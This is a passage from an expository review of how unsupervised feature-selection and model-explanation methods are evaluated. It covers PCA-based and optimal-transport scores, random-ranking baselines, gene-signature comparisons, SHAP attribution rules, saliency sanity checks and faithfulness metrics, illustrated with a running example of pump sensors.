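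However, labels don't always identify a clear winner. In the same experiments, a selector called LLSRFS came first in three of the four clustering comparisons but did worse than random selection at classification on the same datasets and labels. LLSRFS was one of the five selectors given the true number of classes, which may have helped it with clustering.

The reply also doesn't help a practitioner whose own data have no labels. An engineer can adopt the method that won on a benchmark, but she can't check whether it works on her pump. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *A Large-scale Study on Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection*, studied the related problem of choosing an anomaly detector and its settings without labels. They tried seven strategies on 39 tasks with 297 candidate models. None was practically useful, because the models they selected were only about as good as a state-of-the-art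 detector with random settings. *Fast Unsupervised Deep Outlier Model Selection with Hypernetworks* (2023) reports better results from using labelled past datasets to learn to predict how well a detector will do on a new, unlabelled one. The method outperformed eight other approaches in tests on 35 datasets. The engineer wouldn't need labels of her own to use it, but her pump data would have to resemble the past datasets in the ways that affect how well a detector does.

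A benchmark also can't guarantee that resemblance. If its faults were worn bearings, rankings that put vibration first would score well, but the engineer may need pressure and flow if her pump has leaking seals. In Gula and Bertoldo's experiments, components chosen for one type of defect did not reliably suit the others, which suggests that this is a real concern.

Labels can also record only one of several real distinctions in the data. One dataset that Shen and colleagues use contains 213 photographs of ten people showing seven facial expressions. They list ten classes for it, so the labels apparently identify the people. A selector that picked the pixels around the mouth because they separate smiles from frowns would score badly, even though it had found real structure.

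### How far the first principal component turns

Arshad and colleagues know of only one earlier measure for feature selection that uses neither labels nor a trained model, the average angle difference (AAD). Rajabinasab, Lautrup and Zimek (2025) introduced AAD, which relies on principal component analysis (PCA), in *Metrics for Inter-Dataset Similarity with Example Applications in Synthetic Data*.

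We can picture the rows of a table as a cloud of points, with one axis for each feature. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is most spread out. The second is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to the first, and so on. Each component is a weighted mixture of the original features. For example, if temperature and motor current rise together when the pump works harder, the first component may be mostly a mixture of those two.

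To calculate AAD, one finds the first principal component of the full data, a, and then does the following for each feature the selector left out:

1. Set that feature to zero in every row and leave the other features as they were.
2. Find the first principal component of the altered data, a′.
3. Measure the angle between a and a′ as a fraction of a right angle: Δθ = (2/π) × arccos |a · a′|.

AAD is the average of these angles and lies between 0 and 1. A low value is good because removing redundant or uninformative features should barely rotate the component.

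This doesn't always work for redundant features. If vibration and motor current are identical columns and nothing else varies much, the first component points halfway between their axes. Setting motor current to zero turns the component by 45 degrees, so Δθ is 0.5, although vibration still carries all the information. If 100 sensors record the same temperature and dominate the first component, setting any one of them to zero turns the component by less than 6 degrees, a Δθ of 0.064. A selector that discards 99 of the temperature columns and nothing else has an AAD of 0.064. So does one that discards all 100, because AAD measures the effect of removing each feature separately, not of removing them all together.

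Rajabinasab and colleagues tested AAD on 20 datasets with four selection methods. In most cases, the method with the lowest AAD was also the best by F1, clustering accuracy or both. But different methods can be best on each measure, so a random pick from the four would match at least one winner up to half the time, leaving ties aside. AAD also generally fell as the selectors kept more features, which is reassuring but doesn't show that AAD distinguishes good features from bad ones.

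They acknowledge that the result depends on whether one first divides each feature by its standard deviation. Without this rescaling, it also depends on the units of measurement. Recording pressure in pascals instead of bars multiplies its variance by ten billion, which would make pressure the first principal component of data from almost any pump.

### Comparing the selected features with principal components

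Arshad and colleagues instead compare the f features a selector keeps with the first f principal components of the full data, which gives two tables of the same size. The components have the greatest possible variance for their number, but each mixes many features and is hard to interpret. They consider a selector good if the original features it picks come close to this reference while remaining readable.

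Arshad and colleagues measure how close two tables are by optimal transport, which finds the way to turn one pile of earth into another that minimizes the amount of earth moved times the distance. Each row of data counts as an equal lump of earth. If three rows lie at 1, 4 and 6 on a line and the target positions are 2, 5 and 6, the best plan moves the first two lumps by 1 each and leaves the third where it is, for an average distance of 2/3. A smaller average distance means the tables are more alike, so the selector's score is 1 divided by that distance.

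They tried four versions. Earth mover's distance is the exact minimum movement needed to turn one table into the other. The Sinkhorn distance approximates that minimum with less computation. The sliced Wasserstein distance projects both tables onto many lines and averages the minimum movement across those lines. The Gromov-Wasserstein distance compares the distances between rows in one table with those in the other, ignoring where the rows lie.

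The last version seems best suited to the task. In their ordinary forms, the other three treat columns in the same position in the two tables as if they had the same meaning. They might compare vibration with the first principal component only because both come first, so reordering the features could change the score.

The experiment covered eight datasets, each with many features. The selectors were variance, a correlation method, the Laplacian Score and two recent methods called SCFS and VCSDFS, with random selection as a sixth entry. Arshad and colleagues scored them with nine measures:

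- accuracy and AUC of a random forest that learned to predict the classes
- clustering accuracy and NMI of k-means, which received the true number of classes
- AAD
- the four transport scores.

The Gromov-Wasserstein and sliced scores agreed to some extent with the two classification measures, with ordinary correlations between 0.29 and 0.37 and rank correlations between 0.26 and 0.33. AAD also correlated positively with these measures, but more weakly. The earth mover's distance and Sinkhorn scores correlated negatively with them. On Isolet, one of the eight datasets, these two scores largely reversed the classification measures' ranking and rated the two weakest selectors best.

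Even a correlation of 0.37 is modest, since a linear relationship with the transport score would explain about 14% of the variation in the classification score. The correlations are also aggregates, and Arshad and colleagues note that they haven't examined how the relationship varies between datasets or numbers of features. They see the results as evidence that the framework can be used to predict performance on later tasks, but describe the study as a proof of concept that doesn't settle which measures are best.

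They also argue that a measure that disagrees with the classification scores isn't necessarily wrong, since it may capture another aspect of quality. This may be true, but if earth mover's distance and Gromov-Wasserstein rank the engineer's selectors in opposite orders, she needs a reason to prefer one of them. The strongest evidence from the experiment is that Gromov-Wasserstein agrees better with scores based on labels. If she relied on that evidence, she would be using labels from other people's data to choose a label-free measure, so she would still depend on the benchmark resembling her pump.

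Arshad and colleagues also list technical limitations. Optimal transport takes a lot of computation on large datasets, and faster approximations may introduce randomness, so the same selection could get different scores. PCA also can't produce more components than there are rows or features. A lung cancer dataset that Shen and colleagues used has 203 rows and 3,312 features, so PCA couldn't provide a large enough reference if a selector kept more than about 6% of the features. Since the Gromov-Wasserstein distance can compare tables with different numbers of columns, Arshad and colleagues suggest using it to compare the selected features directly with the full data. This would remove the need for PCA and therefore the limit on the number of features.

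### High variance and rare faults

Both AAD and the transport framework can run on any table of numbers, with or without labels. But the user has to accept that the important features are those that reproduce the directions of greatest variance. Data can vary for any reason, so these features may not reflect a distinction that anybody cares about, as labels do.

Rare faults may contribute very little to the variance in the data. Suppose the pump's temperature follows a daily cycle with a variance of 25, while its vibration is around 2.5 with a variance of 0.09. If vibration rises to 4 during 20 of the week's 10,080 minutes, those minutes add less than 0.005 to its variance. The first principal component will be almost entirely temperature, so discarding vibration will barely change the component's direction. A selector that drops the only sensor showing the fault would therefore get an excellent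 AAD.

Rescaling each sensor to the same variance reduces this effect. But the first component then tends to follow whichever sensors' readings change together, such as temperature, current and flow when the load changes. Vibration will still have little weight if it normally varies independently of the other readings.

Research on images supports this concern. Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020), in *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, ran photographs of products through a pre-trained network and calculated the principal components of its outputs for the normal ones. The components with little variance among normal photographs were crucial for recognising defects. *SubspaceAD* (Lendering, Akdag and Bondarev, 2026) uses a similar idea to detect defects. It keeps the components that account for 99% of the variance in normal images, then scores a new image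 by how much of it those components fail to reproduce. Using a single normal photograph per product, plus rotated copies, it achieved an AUC of 97.1% on a standard collection of industrial defects. A reference made of the leading components would leave out the part of the data where the defects were visible.

*Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) found that low-variance components contained nothing critical for classifying ordinary images but helped detect unusual ones. A measure could therefore agree with classification accuracy and still undervalue the features that an anomaly detector needs. The correlations in Arshad and colleagues' transport experiment don't test this possibility, because none of its nine measures involved detecting anomalies.

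Large anomalies can have the opposite effect. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (2017) notes that outlying points often attract the first principal components. If the pump's vibration had risen to 12 instead of 4, those 20 minutes would have tripled its variance. On rescaled data, several sensors that jumped together could dominate the first component. A preference for high variance may then favour the right sensors, but the engineer can't know in advance which kind of fault she has.

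Choosing low-variance components instead would not be a safe correction. Gula and Bertoldo compared a free choice of components with two fixed rules, which kept those with either the most or the least variance. Both rules generally did much worse, even at their best number of components. Gula and Bertoldo suspect that any rule based on variance alone will include irrelevant components. However, their free choice used labelled defects and failed to carry over to new ones.

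## Would a random ranking score as well?

No fixed selection score marks a useless ranking, whether or not the score uses labels. An AUC of 0.5 means a classifier is guessing, but a classifier trained on randomly chosen features usually scores higher because some of those features carry information. If a detector reaches 0.85 with the top 20 features of a ranking, the ranking may have found the important features, or almost any 20 features may have been enough. In the invented example with four features, the ranking A, B, C, D had a mean of .72, only .16 above the average of .56 for random rankings.

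Researchers usually compare a new method with existing ones. According to *Feature Selection* (2016), a survey with a widely used collection of benchmark datasets, better classification normally means better features. In *Worse than Random* (2027, online May 2026), Rajabinasab, Chelly and colleagues object that a method can beat all its competitors on classification and still be no better than random selection. Also, if one paper finds that B beats A on some datasets and another finds that C beats B on others, we can't conclude that C beats A. Random rankings would give all these studies a common reference point, and they take almost no computation to produce.

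### When random features are good enough

Suppose m of a dataset's d features are informative, and we pick k features at random. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n. There are C(d, k) possible selections, and C(d − m, k) of them contain no informative feature. The chance of getting at least one is therefore

P = 1 − C(d − m, k) / C(d, k)

With 1,000 features, the chances are:

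| Informative features | 5 picked | 20 picked | 100 picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | .41 | .88 | over .99 |
| 10 | .05 | .18 | .65 |
| 2 | .01 | .04 | .19 |

If the 100 informative features in the first row all carry the same information, selecting one of them is as good as selecting 20. A random selection of 20 features includes at least one of them 88% of the time, so even a perfect ranking can hardly beat it. With only two informative features, a random selection of 20 misses both 96% of the time, so a good ranking should score clearly higher.

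Random selection does even worse when features are useful only in combination. If a fault shows up only as a mismatch between two of the 1,000 sensors, a random selection of 20 includes both about once in 2,600 tries. The formula also ignores any harm from selecting uninformative features, which can be considerable for a model that weights every feature equally.

### Eight selectors and a hundred random rankings

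Rajabinasab and colleagues tested eight unsupervised selectors on 23 datasets from the collection that accompanies the survey. The datasets cover gene activity, photographs, speech and mass spectrometry, and have between 325 and 22,283 features. Nineteen have more features than rows. Variance, a correlation method, the Laplacian Score and MCFS, which selects features that preserve clusters, are well-established selectors. The other four, SCFS, SOGFS, LLSRFS and VCSDFS, are more recent.

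They produced each random ranking by giving every feature a random number between 0 and 1 and sorting the features by it. They did this 100 times per dataset and calculated the mean and standard deviation of the scores. They evaluated all the rankings with five types of classifier, using accuracy and AUC, and with k-means, using clustering accuracy and NMI. One experiment kept from 5% to 100% of the features and the other from 0.5% to 10%. Each ranking's score was its average over the range. There were 24 comparisons across the two experiments, 20 for classification and four for clustering.

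In each comparison, the researchers ranked the nine entries on every dataset and tested the differences with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. For two methods, this test orders the differences between their scores on each dataset by size and checks whether one method has more and larger wins than chance would produce. Nine entries form 36 pairs, so at the usual threshold of 0.05 we would expect one or two false discoveries even if all the methods were equally good. The researchers therefore applied Holm's correction, which makes the threshold stricter when there are many tests.

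No selector was significantly better than random in any of the 24 comparisons, and random selection always finished in the top five. When a selector finished ahead of random, the difference in average rank was less than two places. Even a lenient significance threshold of 0.2 gave only one significant win, by MCFS with one classifier. The correlation method was significantly worse than random in several comparisons, VCSDFS in two, and LLSRFS in one.

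The best selector depended on the task. SCFS and MCFS did best at classification, and LLSRFS and the Laplacian Score did best at clustering. SCFS and MCFS had some help from the labels, since both received the true number of classes. In *On Evaluation of Unsupervised Feature Selection for Pattern Classification*, Kim, Kim and Lee (2026) similarly found that the order of the selectors changed with the type of dataset. On 21 datasets whose rows can have several labels, it differed markedly from the order reported with single labels.

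### Better on genes, worse on photographs

The lack of significant wins doesn't mean that the selectors behave like random rankings. Rajabinasab and colleagues also calculated a z-score for each result:

z = (score − mean of the random scores) / standard deviation of the random scores

A selector scored more than two standard deviations below the random mean in 34% of cases and more than two above it in 21%. If the random scores roughly follow a normal distribution, another random ranking would score that far from the mean, in either direction, only about 5% of the time. The selectors were therefore finding some kind of structure, but it lowered their scores more often than it raised them.

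The variance ranking did worse than random at classification on all seven image datasets. The correlation method and the Laplacian Score did worse than random on most of them, usually by more than five standard deviations. Rajabinasab and colleagues think this happened because these methods chose many neighbouring pixels that carried nearly the same information, while random selection picked pixels from across the whole image. On a pump with five vibration sensors that give similar readings, the same methods might rank all five at the top.

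About two thirds of the scores more than two standard deviations above random came from gene data. A large share is expected, because 12 of the 23 datasets contain gene data. But the result suggests that a selector can be useful for one type of data without having a significant advantage across the whole collection. A biologist might reasonably use such a selector if she tests it on other gene data and doesn't rely on the datasets where it happened to do well.

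The results also fit the probability calculation. Random selection had its lowest classification scores on Madelon, an artificial dataset with a few relevant features among 500, and Variance and the Laplacian Score clearly beat random selection there. On four of the image datasets, random selection was close to the maximum classification score, so a better ranking had almost no room to improve on it. On four datasets, the NMI of random selection was near zero, but most of the other methods stayed near zero too, so there was little to compare.

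On every dataset, the scores of random rankings varied more over the first 10% of features than over the full range, and the gap between the best and worst random ranking reached about 0.2. A researcher who draws only one random ranking could therefore get a baseline that is far too easy or too hard. The smallest selection, half a percent of the features, was about three features in the speech dataset but 111 in the largest gene dataset. If 1% of those genes were informative, 111 random genes would include at least one informative gene about two thirds of the time.

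Chelly and colleagues, who include all four researchers behind *Worse than Random*, beat random selection in some tests on the same 23 datasets with their own selector, LIDFS. It treats each feature as a point whose coordinates are its values in all the rows, so similar features are close together. It keeps one representative from each neighbourhood and moves the others down the ranking. With a random forest as the classifier, LIDFS was significantly better than random for accuracy in both ranges, and for AUC over the first 10% of features. No selector was significantly better than random at clustering. Since LIDFS is designed to avoid redundant features, its success supports the explanation for the failures on photographs. But Chelly and colleagues developed and tested it on datasets they already knew, so it would be good to see results on new data.

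### Random genes that predict survival

Cancer researchers have had the same problem with gene signatures, which are sets of genes whose activity is associated with how patients fare. *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome* compares each of 47 published signatures with 1,000 random gene sets of the same size. It confirms that 42 of the 47 are associated with outcome. However, 11 had a weaker association than the median random set, and only 18 had a stronger one than 95% of them.

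If the published signatures had been no better than random, we would expect about 23 below the median and two or three in the top 5%. As a group, they were clearly better than chance. But most failed the test that would have supported a claim about their particular genes, and most were meant to suggest that those genes were biologically relevant. The feature-selection test for explanations relies on a similar inference.

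In a more encouraging example, *A multi-gene signature predicts outcome in patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* reports that a 36-gene signature did better than most of the more than five million random signatures it was compared with. The real signature came from an initial pool of 225 genes, so the researchers drew 225 genes at random each time and put them through the same procedure. Of the random signatures, 1,138 were significantly associated with outcome in all three validation groups of patients, but none of these held up in a fourth group after correction for multiple tests. With enough random attempts, some will pass several checks by luck, so it helps to hold back some data for a final check.

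### Random rankings in tests of explanations

Some tests of explanations include random controls, as in ROAR and *Detect, Explain, Interpret*. *Human readable network troubleshooting based on anomaly detection and feature scoring* (2021) describes two ways to rank the features behind a network fault, and an earlier version compared them with random and alphabetical order. Alphabetical order is a sensible control when an engineer would otherwise go through an alphabetical list of measurements, because an explanation would need to rank the relevant ones higher than that list does to save her time.

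The random control is less prominent in the feature-selection tests on Isolation Forests. Carletti and colleagues compared DIFFI with two other selectors but not with random order. The researchers who introduced ExIFFI added what they called a "casual" feature selection, presumably a random one, to show the overall trend in performance, but they didn't include it in their summary score, AUC_FS. Random rankings average 0 on that score, so we need to know how far from 0 a single random ranking is likely to be.

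We can calculate this for the artificial Xaxis data because the score depends almost entirely on the position of the one relevant feature. A random ranking is equally likely to put that feature in any of the six positions, which give scores of about ±4.7, ±2.8 and ±0.9, so the standard deviation is about 3.2. A random ranking has a one in six chance of getting the highest possible score. DIFFI's score of 4.73 is therefore weak evidence by itself, even though no ranking could have done noticeably better.

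### From thousands of features to five sensors

The selectors in *Worse than Random* don't explain a trained model and weren't tested on anomaly detection, so the results can't show that DIFFI or ExIFFI is no better than chance. An explanation method has access to the detector, which may help it find features that a general-purpose selector would miss.

The tables in tests on Isolation Forests also have far fewer features. The first test of DIFFI used tables with at most 166 features, and Arcudi and colleagues used at most 33 in their work on FuBIF. Smaller tables may contain fewer duplicate features, which would make random rankings score worse. Random rankings could do even worse in anomaly detection if a fault appears in only one sensor. Irrelevant features also waste some of an Isolation Forest's random cuts.

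When a dataset has few features, even a small random selection covers a large share of them. If only one of d features matters, the chance that a random ranking places it among the first k is k/d. With five sensors, a random pair includes the one that matters 40% of the time. Averaged over all values of k below d, the chance is one half, however many features there are. Random rankings will therefore score fairly high on a metric that averages over all values of k.

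Small tables also limit how far any ranking can score above the average. The four invented features have 24 possible rankings, and the standard deviation of their mean scores is about .10. A, B, C, D scores highest, but it is only 1.7 standard deviations above the average, so no ranking could reach a z-score of 2. It's clearer to report the fraction of possible rankings that score at least as well, which here is one in 24, counting A, B, C, D itself.

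Six features have 720 rankings but only 63 non-empty subsets. Instead of drawing random rankings, a researcher can evaluate each subset once and then calculate the score of every ranking exactly, apart from the randomness of training. With 21 features, there are about two million subsets, so drawing random rankings is more practical.

### What a comparison should report

Rajabinasab and colleagues recommend reporting the mean and standard deviation of the scores of many random rankings, along with z-scores and statistical tests over several datasets. The random rankings should be scored with the same values of k, type of final model and performance measure as the method under test. With 100 random rankings, the smallest possible p-value for a single dataset is 1/101, or about 0.01, because the tested ranking is included in the count.

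Each random ranking also needs the same number of training runs as the real one. Suppose the true scores of random rankings have a standard deviation of .03, and training adds noise with a standard deviation of .05. If we train only once per random ranking, the observed standard deviation is √(.03² + .05²), or about .058. A ranking that is .06 above the random mean would then have a z-score of about 1 instead of 2, even if we had measured its own score perfectly. For the six datasets and 30 training runs in the DIFFI experiment, 100 random rankings would require 900,000 forests. If the score is an average over runs, one run per ranking gives an unbiased estimate of the random mean, so 30,000 forests would be enough for a researcher who wants only that mean.

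Repeating an experiment with different seeds, as Frizzo and colleagues did, shows whether a method would get a similar score again. It doesn't show whether the method beats a random ranking, because a useless ranking can get the same mediocre score every time. Some of the runs should also start from a rebuilt model and a new ranking.

A comparison with ranking by variance shows whether a complicated method improves on a calculation that takes one line of code. This comparison should be used alongside random rankings, because variance did worse than random on the photographs. Ranking by variance is meaningless if every feature has been rescaled to the same variance, but a ranking by kurtosis, which Yang and colleagues used, could then replace it.

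Comparing the selected features with the full set shows how much selection helps or hurts. In the invented example, the detector scored .80 with A and B alone and .70 with all four features, so leaving out C and D improved it. Some papers on feature selection use the full set as their only baseline, but Rajabinasab and colleagues point out that this baseline is easy to beat when many of the features are redundant or noisy.

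Finally, a claim that one method is generally better needs results from enough datasets. More training runs on the same dataset make the method's score on that dataset more precise, but they don't show how it would do on another. The 44 comparisons in the ExIFFI experiment came from only 11 datasets. With five datasets, a method that wins on every one has a two-sided p-value of 0.0625 in the Wilcoxon test, which isn't significant at 0.05. With six, the p-value is about 0.031, which is significant against one competitor. With two competitors, however, Holm's correction lowers the first threshold to 0.025. DIFFI had two competitors and six datasets, so even winning on all six would not have been significant under this procedure.

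The choice of datasets matters as much as their number. A dataset adds little except noise if random rankings already score close to the maximum on it, or if every method scores close to zero. To check for this, a researcher can run the random rankings first and choose the datasets before seeing how her own method scores.

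## Can a faithful explanation score badly, and an unfaithful one well?

A ranking that clearly beats random order can still be wrong about the model it came from. It may correctly describe what the trained model relies on, which features carry information about the outcome, or which subset would suit a new model best. The feature-selection test measures how well a subset suits a new model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defines faithfulness as whether an explanation reports what the model actually does, so faithfulness concerns the trained model. A ranking is often right about all three, because good models tend to rely on informative features and informative features tend to make good subsets. When it is not, the test can penalise an accurate explanation.

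### Four counterexamples

Suppose the pump's temperature sensor has a loose connection and jumps to extreme readings at random moments. An Isolation Forest isolates those moments almost immediately, so temperature dominates its anomaly scores even though the jumps have nothing to do with faults. A faithful ranking therefore puts temperature first. A new detector trained on temperature alone finds hardly any faults, so the ranking scores badly. Yet the ranking is valuable because it would show the engineer that her detector is reacting to a loose connection.

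Now suppose the pump has two vibration sensors with identical readings. A detector scores .60 with one of them, .60 with both, and .85 with one of them and flow. A linear model might give each vibration sensor a weight of 2 and flow a weight of 1. A faithful ranking then puts both vibration sensors ahead of flow. This ranking describes the model accurately, but its top two features score only .60 because the second vibration sensor adds no information.

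Features can also be informative only in combination. Suppose motor current and flow are each high half of the time and low the other half, and the pump is faulty whenever one is high and the other is low. Neither sensor alone predicts faults better than chance, but together they identify every fault. Vibration matches the pump's state 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to the other two sensors. A model that has learned the exact rule doesn't use vibration, so a faithful ranking places it last.

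The table compares the faithful ranking in each case with an unfaithful one that scores higher. The numbers in the first two rows are invented, and those in the third follow from the description. Performance is average precision in the first row and accuracy in the third, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Case | Faithful ranking | Curve (mean) | Unfaithful ranking | Curve (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
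| Loose sensor | temperature, vibration | .02, .40 (.21) | vibration, temperature | .70, .40 (.55) |
| Identical sensors | vibration, copy, flow | .60, .60, .85 (.68) | vibration, flow, copy | .60, .85, .85 (.77) |
| Mismatch | current, flow, vibration | .50, 1.00, 1.00 (.83) | vibration, current, flow | .90, .90, 1.00 (.93) |

In the mismatch case, a study that started its curve at two features would prefer the faithful ranking.

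A method can also score well without using the model, as the Laplacian Score and SPEC did in the comparison with DIFFI. Both would produce the same ranking for any detector trained on the same table. If two detectors relied on different sensors, that ranking would be wrong about at least one of them, but its feature-selection score wouldn't show the error.

Researchers disagree about whether a faithful ranking is the right one. In Hooker and colleagues' small test, the model used 12 uninformative features to subtract noise from the other four. Statisticians call such features suppressors. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that counts a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. By that standard, the 12 features should get no importance, even though the model relied on them.

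### True to the model or true to the data?

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) discusses the same conflict within SHAP. To measure what a feature adds to a combination of others, SHAP needs a rule for filling in the features that are still unknown. The interventional rule ignores the known features when filling in the rest, while the observational rule uses values that usually occur with the known ones.

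For example, suppose a model's output is 2 × vibration, and it ignores motor current. Both sensors are on a standard scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, their correlation is 0.8, and both currently read 1. The interventional rule gives vibration a credit of 2 and current 0. Under the observational rule, someone who knows only the current would expect vibration to be 0.8 and the output to be 1.6. SHAP averages over the two orders in which the readings can become known:

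- Current gets 1.6 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, for an average of 0.8.
- Vibration gets 2 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, for an average of 1.2.

The observational rule therefore gives current 40% of the credit, although the model never uses it.

Chen and colleagues found the same effect in health survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, so the interventional rule gave it no importance, while the observational rule gave it some because body mass index correlates with the inputs. However, the interventional rule can evaluate the model on impossible combinations, such as a very large waist with a very low body mass index.

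Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the application. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what the bank's model did, so her explanation should be true to the model. They trained a logistic regression on real loans, ranked each applicant's features under both rules, and replaced up to ten of them, in rank order, with their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking.

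This result was guaranteed, however. For a linear model, the interventional credit of a feature is

φ = β(x − μ)

where β is the feature's weight, x its value and μ its average. That is exactly how much the model's log odds of default fall when someone replaces x with μ. The test and the explanation perform the same calculation.

An explanation for a biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response should be true to the data, because she doesn't care about a particular model. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and ignore the others. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes at each position in the list than the interventional ranking, and both beat random order.

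They got a similar improvement by keeping the interventional rule and replacing the Lasso with an Elastic Net, which spreads its weights over correlated features. This took seconds, while the preparatory calculation for the observational rule took six hours. The result also means that the second sensor in the identical-sensor example is a problem only for some models. A Lasso might give the copy no weight, and then the faithful ranking would put it last and score well.

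The feature-selection test doesn't fit either goal. A biologist may want ten correlated genes near the top of her list because any of them could be the cause, but the test penalises a ranking whose top features carry overlapping information. Being true to the data is therefore a different standard from being the best subset for a new model. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice of rule for SHAP as a source of controversy.

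### Does the explanation change when the model does?

A faithful explanation must at least depend on the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this on image classifiers in two ways. In the model-randomisation check, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the explanations before and after. In the data-randomisation check, they trained a network on shuffled labels. It memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. If an explanation stays the same under these changes, it can't be describing what the network learned.

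Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations change when a model's weights are randomised. Gradient maps and GradCAM changed substantially and passed, while Guided Backprop barely changed and failed. Integrated Gradients had a mixed result. Randomising the top layers reduced the correlation between its old and new scores to about zero, but the scores' absolute sizes stayed similar, and the outline of a bird remained visible in the map. Anyone who ranked the pixels by absolute size would have missed most of the change.

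The check's results also depend on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Both plain gradients and Guided Backprop passed on these images, so the check gave no reason to prefer one over the other. Passing is weak evidence of faithfulness in any case. A method that computed importance by scrambling the model's weights would pass because its output would differ for every model, even though it wouldn't explain any of them.

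The check is still a useful addition to the feature-selection test because it catches a different error. The Laplacian Score would fail it, however well its features worked in a new detector. An Isolation Forest has no learned weights to randomise and no labels to shuffle, but a researcher could train one that never splits on vibration. A faithful method should then give vibration no importance, while the Laplacian Score would give it the same score as before.

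### Benchmarks with known importance

Even when we know which features in a synthetic dataset are relevant, we can't be sure a model trained on it relies on them, because it may not have learned the intended rule. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by setting the weights of small neural networks by hand, so that each network performs one kind of reasoning. In one network, for example, a feature can cancel the effect of another, much as a patient's normal temperature is no longer reassuring if she has just taken a drug to reduce fever.

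They compared seven explanation methods on 1,000 data points per network and repeated the experiment five times. The table shows the mean squared error against the known importance for four of the methods, where 0 is a perfect match. Gradient × input multiplies each feature's value by the model's sensitivity to it. Shapley sampling estimates SHAP-style credits from random orders of the features.

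| Method | Weighted sum | Cancelling features | Interacting features | Logical OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gradient × input | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 3.287 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.352 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.010 |

All four methods explained the weighted sum correctly, but none was best on every network. Which method is best overall would therefore depend on how common each kind of reasoning is in real models. The benchmark also exposed a fault in a popular software library, whose version of a method called DeepLIFT had an average error of 62.9 on one network. The error fell to 0 when Lee and colleagues applied the method as its inventors had recommended.

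"Known importance" depends on how it is calculated. Lee and colleagues replaced inputs with a reference value, usually 0. When features interact, there can be several reasonable ways to divide the credit, so some of the errors may only reflect a different division. They also acknowledge that results on handmade networks may not carry over to real ones. When they trained ordinary networks on the same data, the errors were generally larger, but part of the increase may have come from the networks failing to learn the rule.

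They also trained image classifiers to recognise shapes on textured backgrounds. When each shape appeared equally often on every background, about 95% of the importance for one type of network fell inside the shape. When some combinations were more common, the network learned to use the background, and the share fell to about 50%. Its test accuracy was 93%, compared with 86% when the combinations were balanced. Someone who assumed that the shape had to matter would have given the second set of explanations a lower score, even though they correctly showed that the network used the background.

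Clark and colleagues tested whether explanations distinguish a feature the model has learned to use from one that merely stands out. They collected 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs and made three training sets. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a watermark. In the second, half of each did, and in the third, none did. The networks trained on the first set clearly used the watermark. Their AUC fell from 0.92 on similar images to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs.

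All five explanation methods gave the watermark high importance, whichever training set the network had used. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance given to the watermark area, while its role in training explained at most 3%. An edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, highlighted much the same areas. Clark and colleagues conclude that visual prominence mostly drives these explanations.

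The networks trained without watermarks may still have been affected by them. Their AUC fell from 0.90 on clean images to 0.87 when half of the images had a watermark. Some of the importance assigned to the watermark may therefore have been correct, but this hardly explains why the scores were so similar for networks that used the watermark so differently.

### Measures of faithfulness also disagree

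Researchers usually have to measure faithfulness without known importance, by changing a model's inputs and watching its output. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of the measures are:

- sufficiency = score with all features − score with only the selected ones (lower is better)
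- comprehensiveness = score with all features − score without the selected ones (higher is better)

Suppose a model uses three sensors (vibration, motor current and flow), and vibration and current carry the same information. The model scores .9 with flow and at least one of the other two, .8 with vibration, current or both but without flow, and .5 with flow alone. An explanation that selects vibration has a sufficiency of .1 and a comprehensiveness of 0, while one that selects flow has a sufficiency of .4 and a comprehensiveness of .1. Selecting vibration therefore gives the better sufficiency (lower is better) and selecting flow the better comprehensiveness (higher is better), even though both measures describe the same model correctly.

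Shanklin and colleagues argue that these measures can conflict without one of them being wrong, because "faithful" leaves several choices open, such as which inputs to compare and what the explanation claims about them. Evaluators, they argue, have to justify those choices based on the setting. The value that replaces a missing input is another choice, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that it can change which method scores best. Shanklin and colleagues analyze only tests of a fixed model, so they leave out ROAR, which retrains the model. Their analysis doesn't cover the feature-selection test for the same reason.

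Researchers can also test the measure itself. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) does this for language models by editing a model and checking how often a measure scores a faithful explanation above an unfaithful one. For the feature-selection test, a researcher could build detectors that rely on known sensors, including useless ones, and count how often the faithful ranking scores higher than an unfaithful one. The example of the loose temperature sensor suggests that the feature-selection test would often fail when a detector relies on a useless sensor.

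### The same kind of detector ranks and grades

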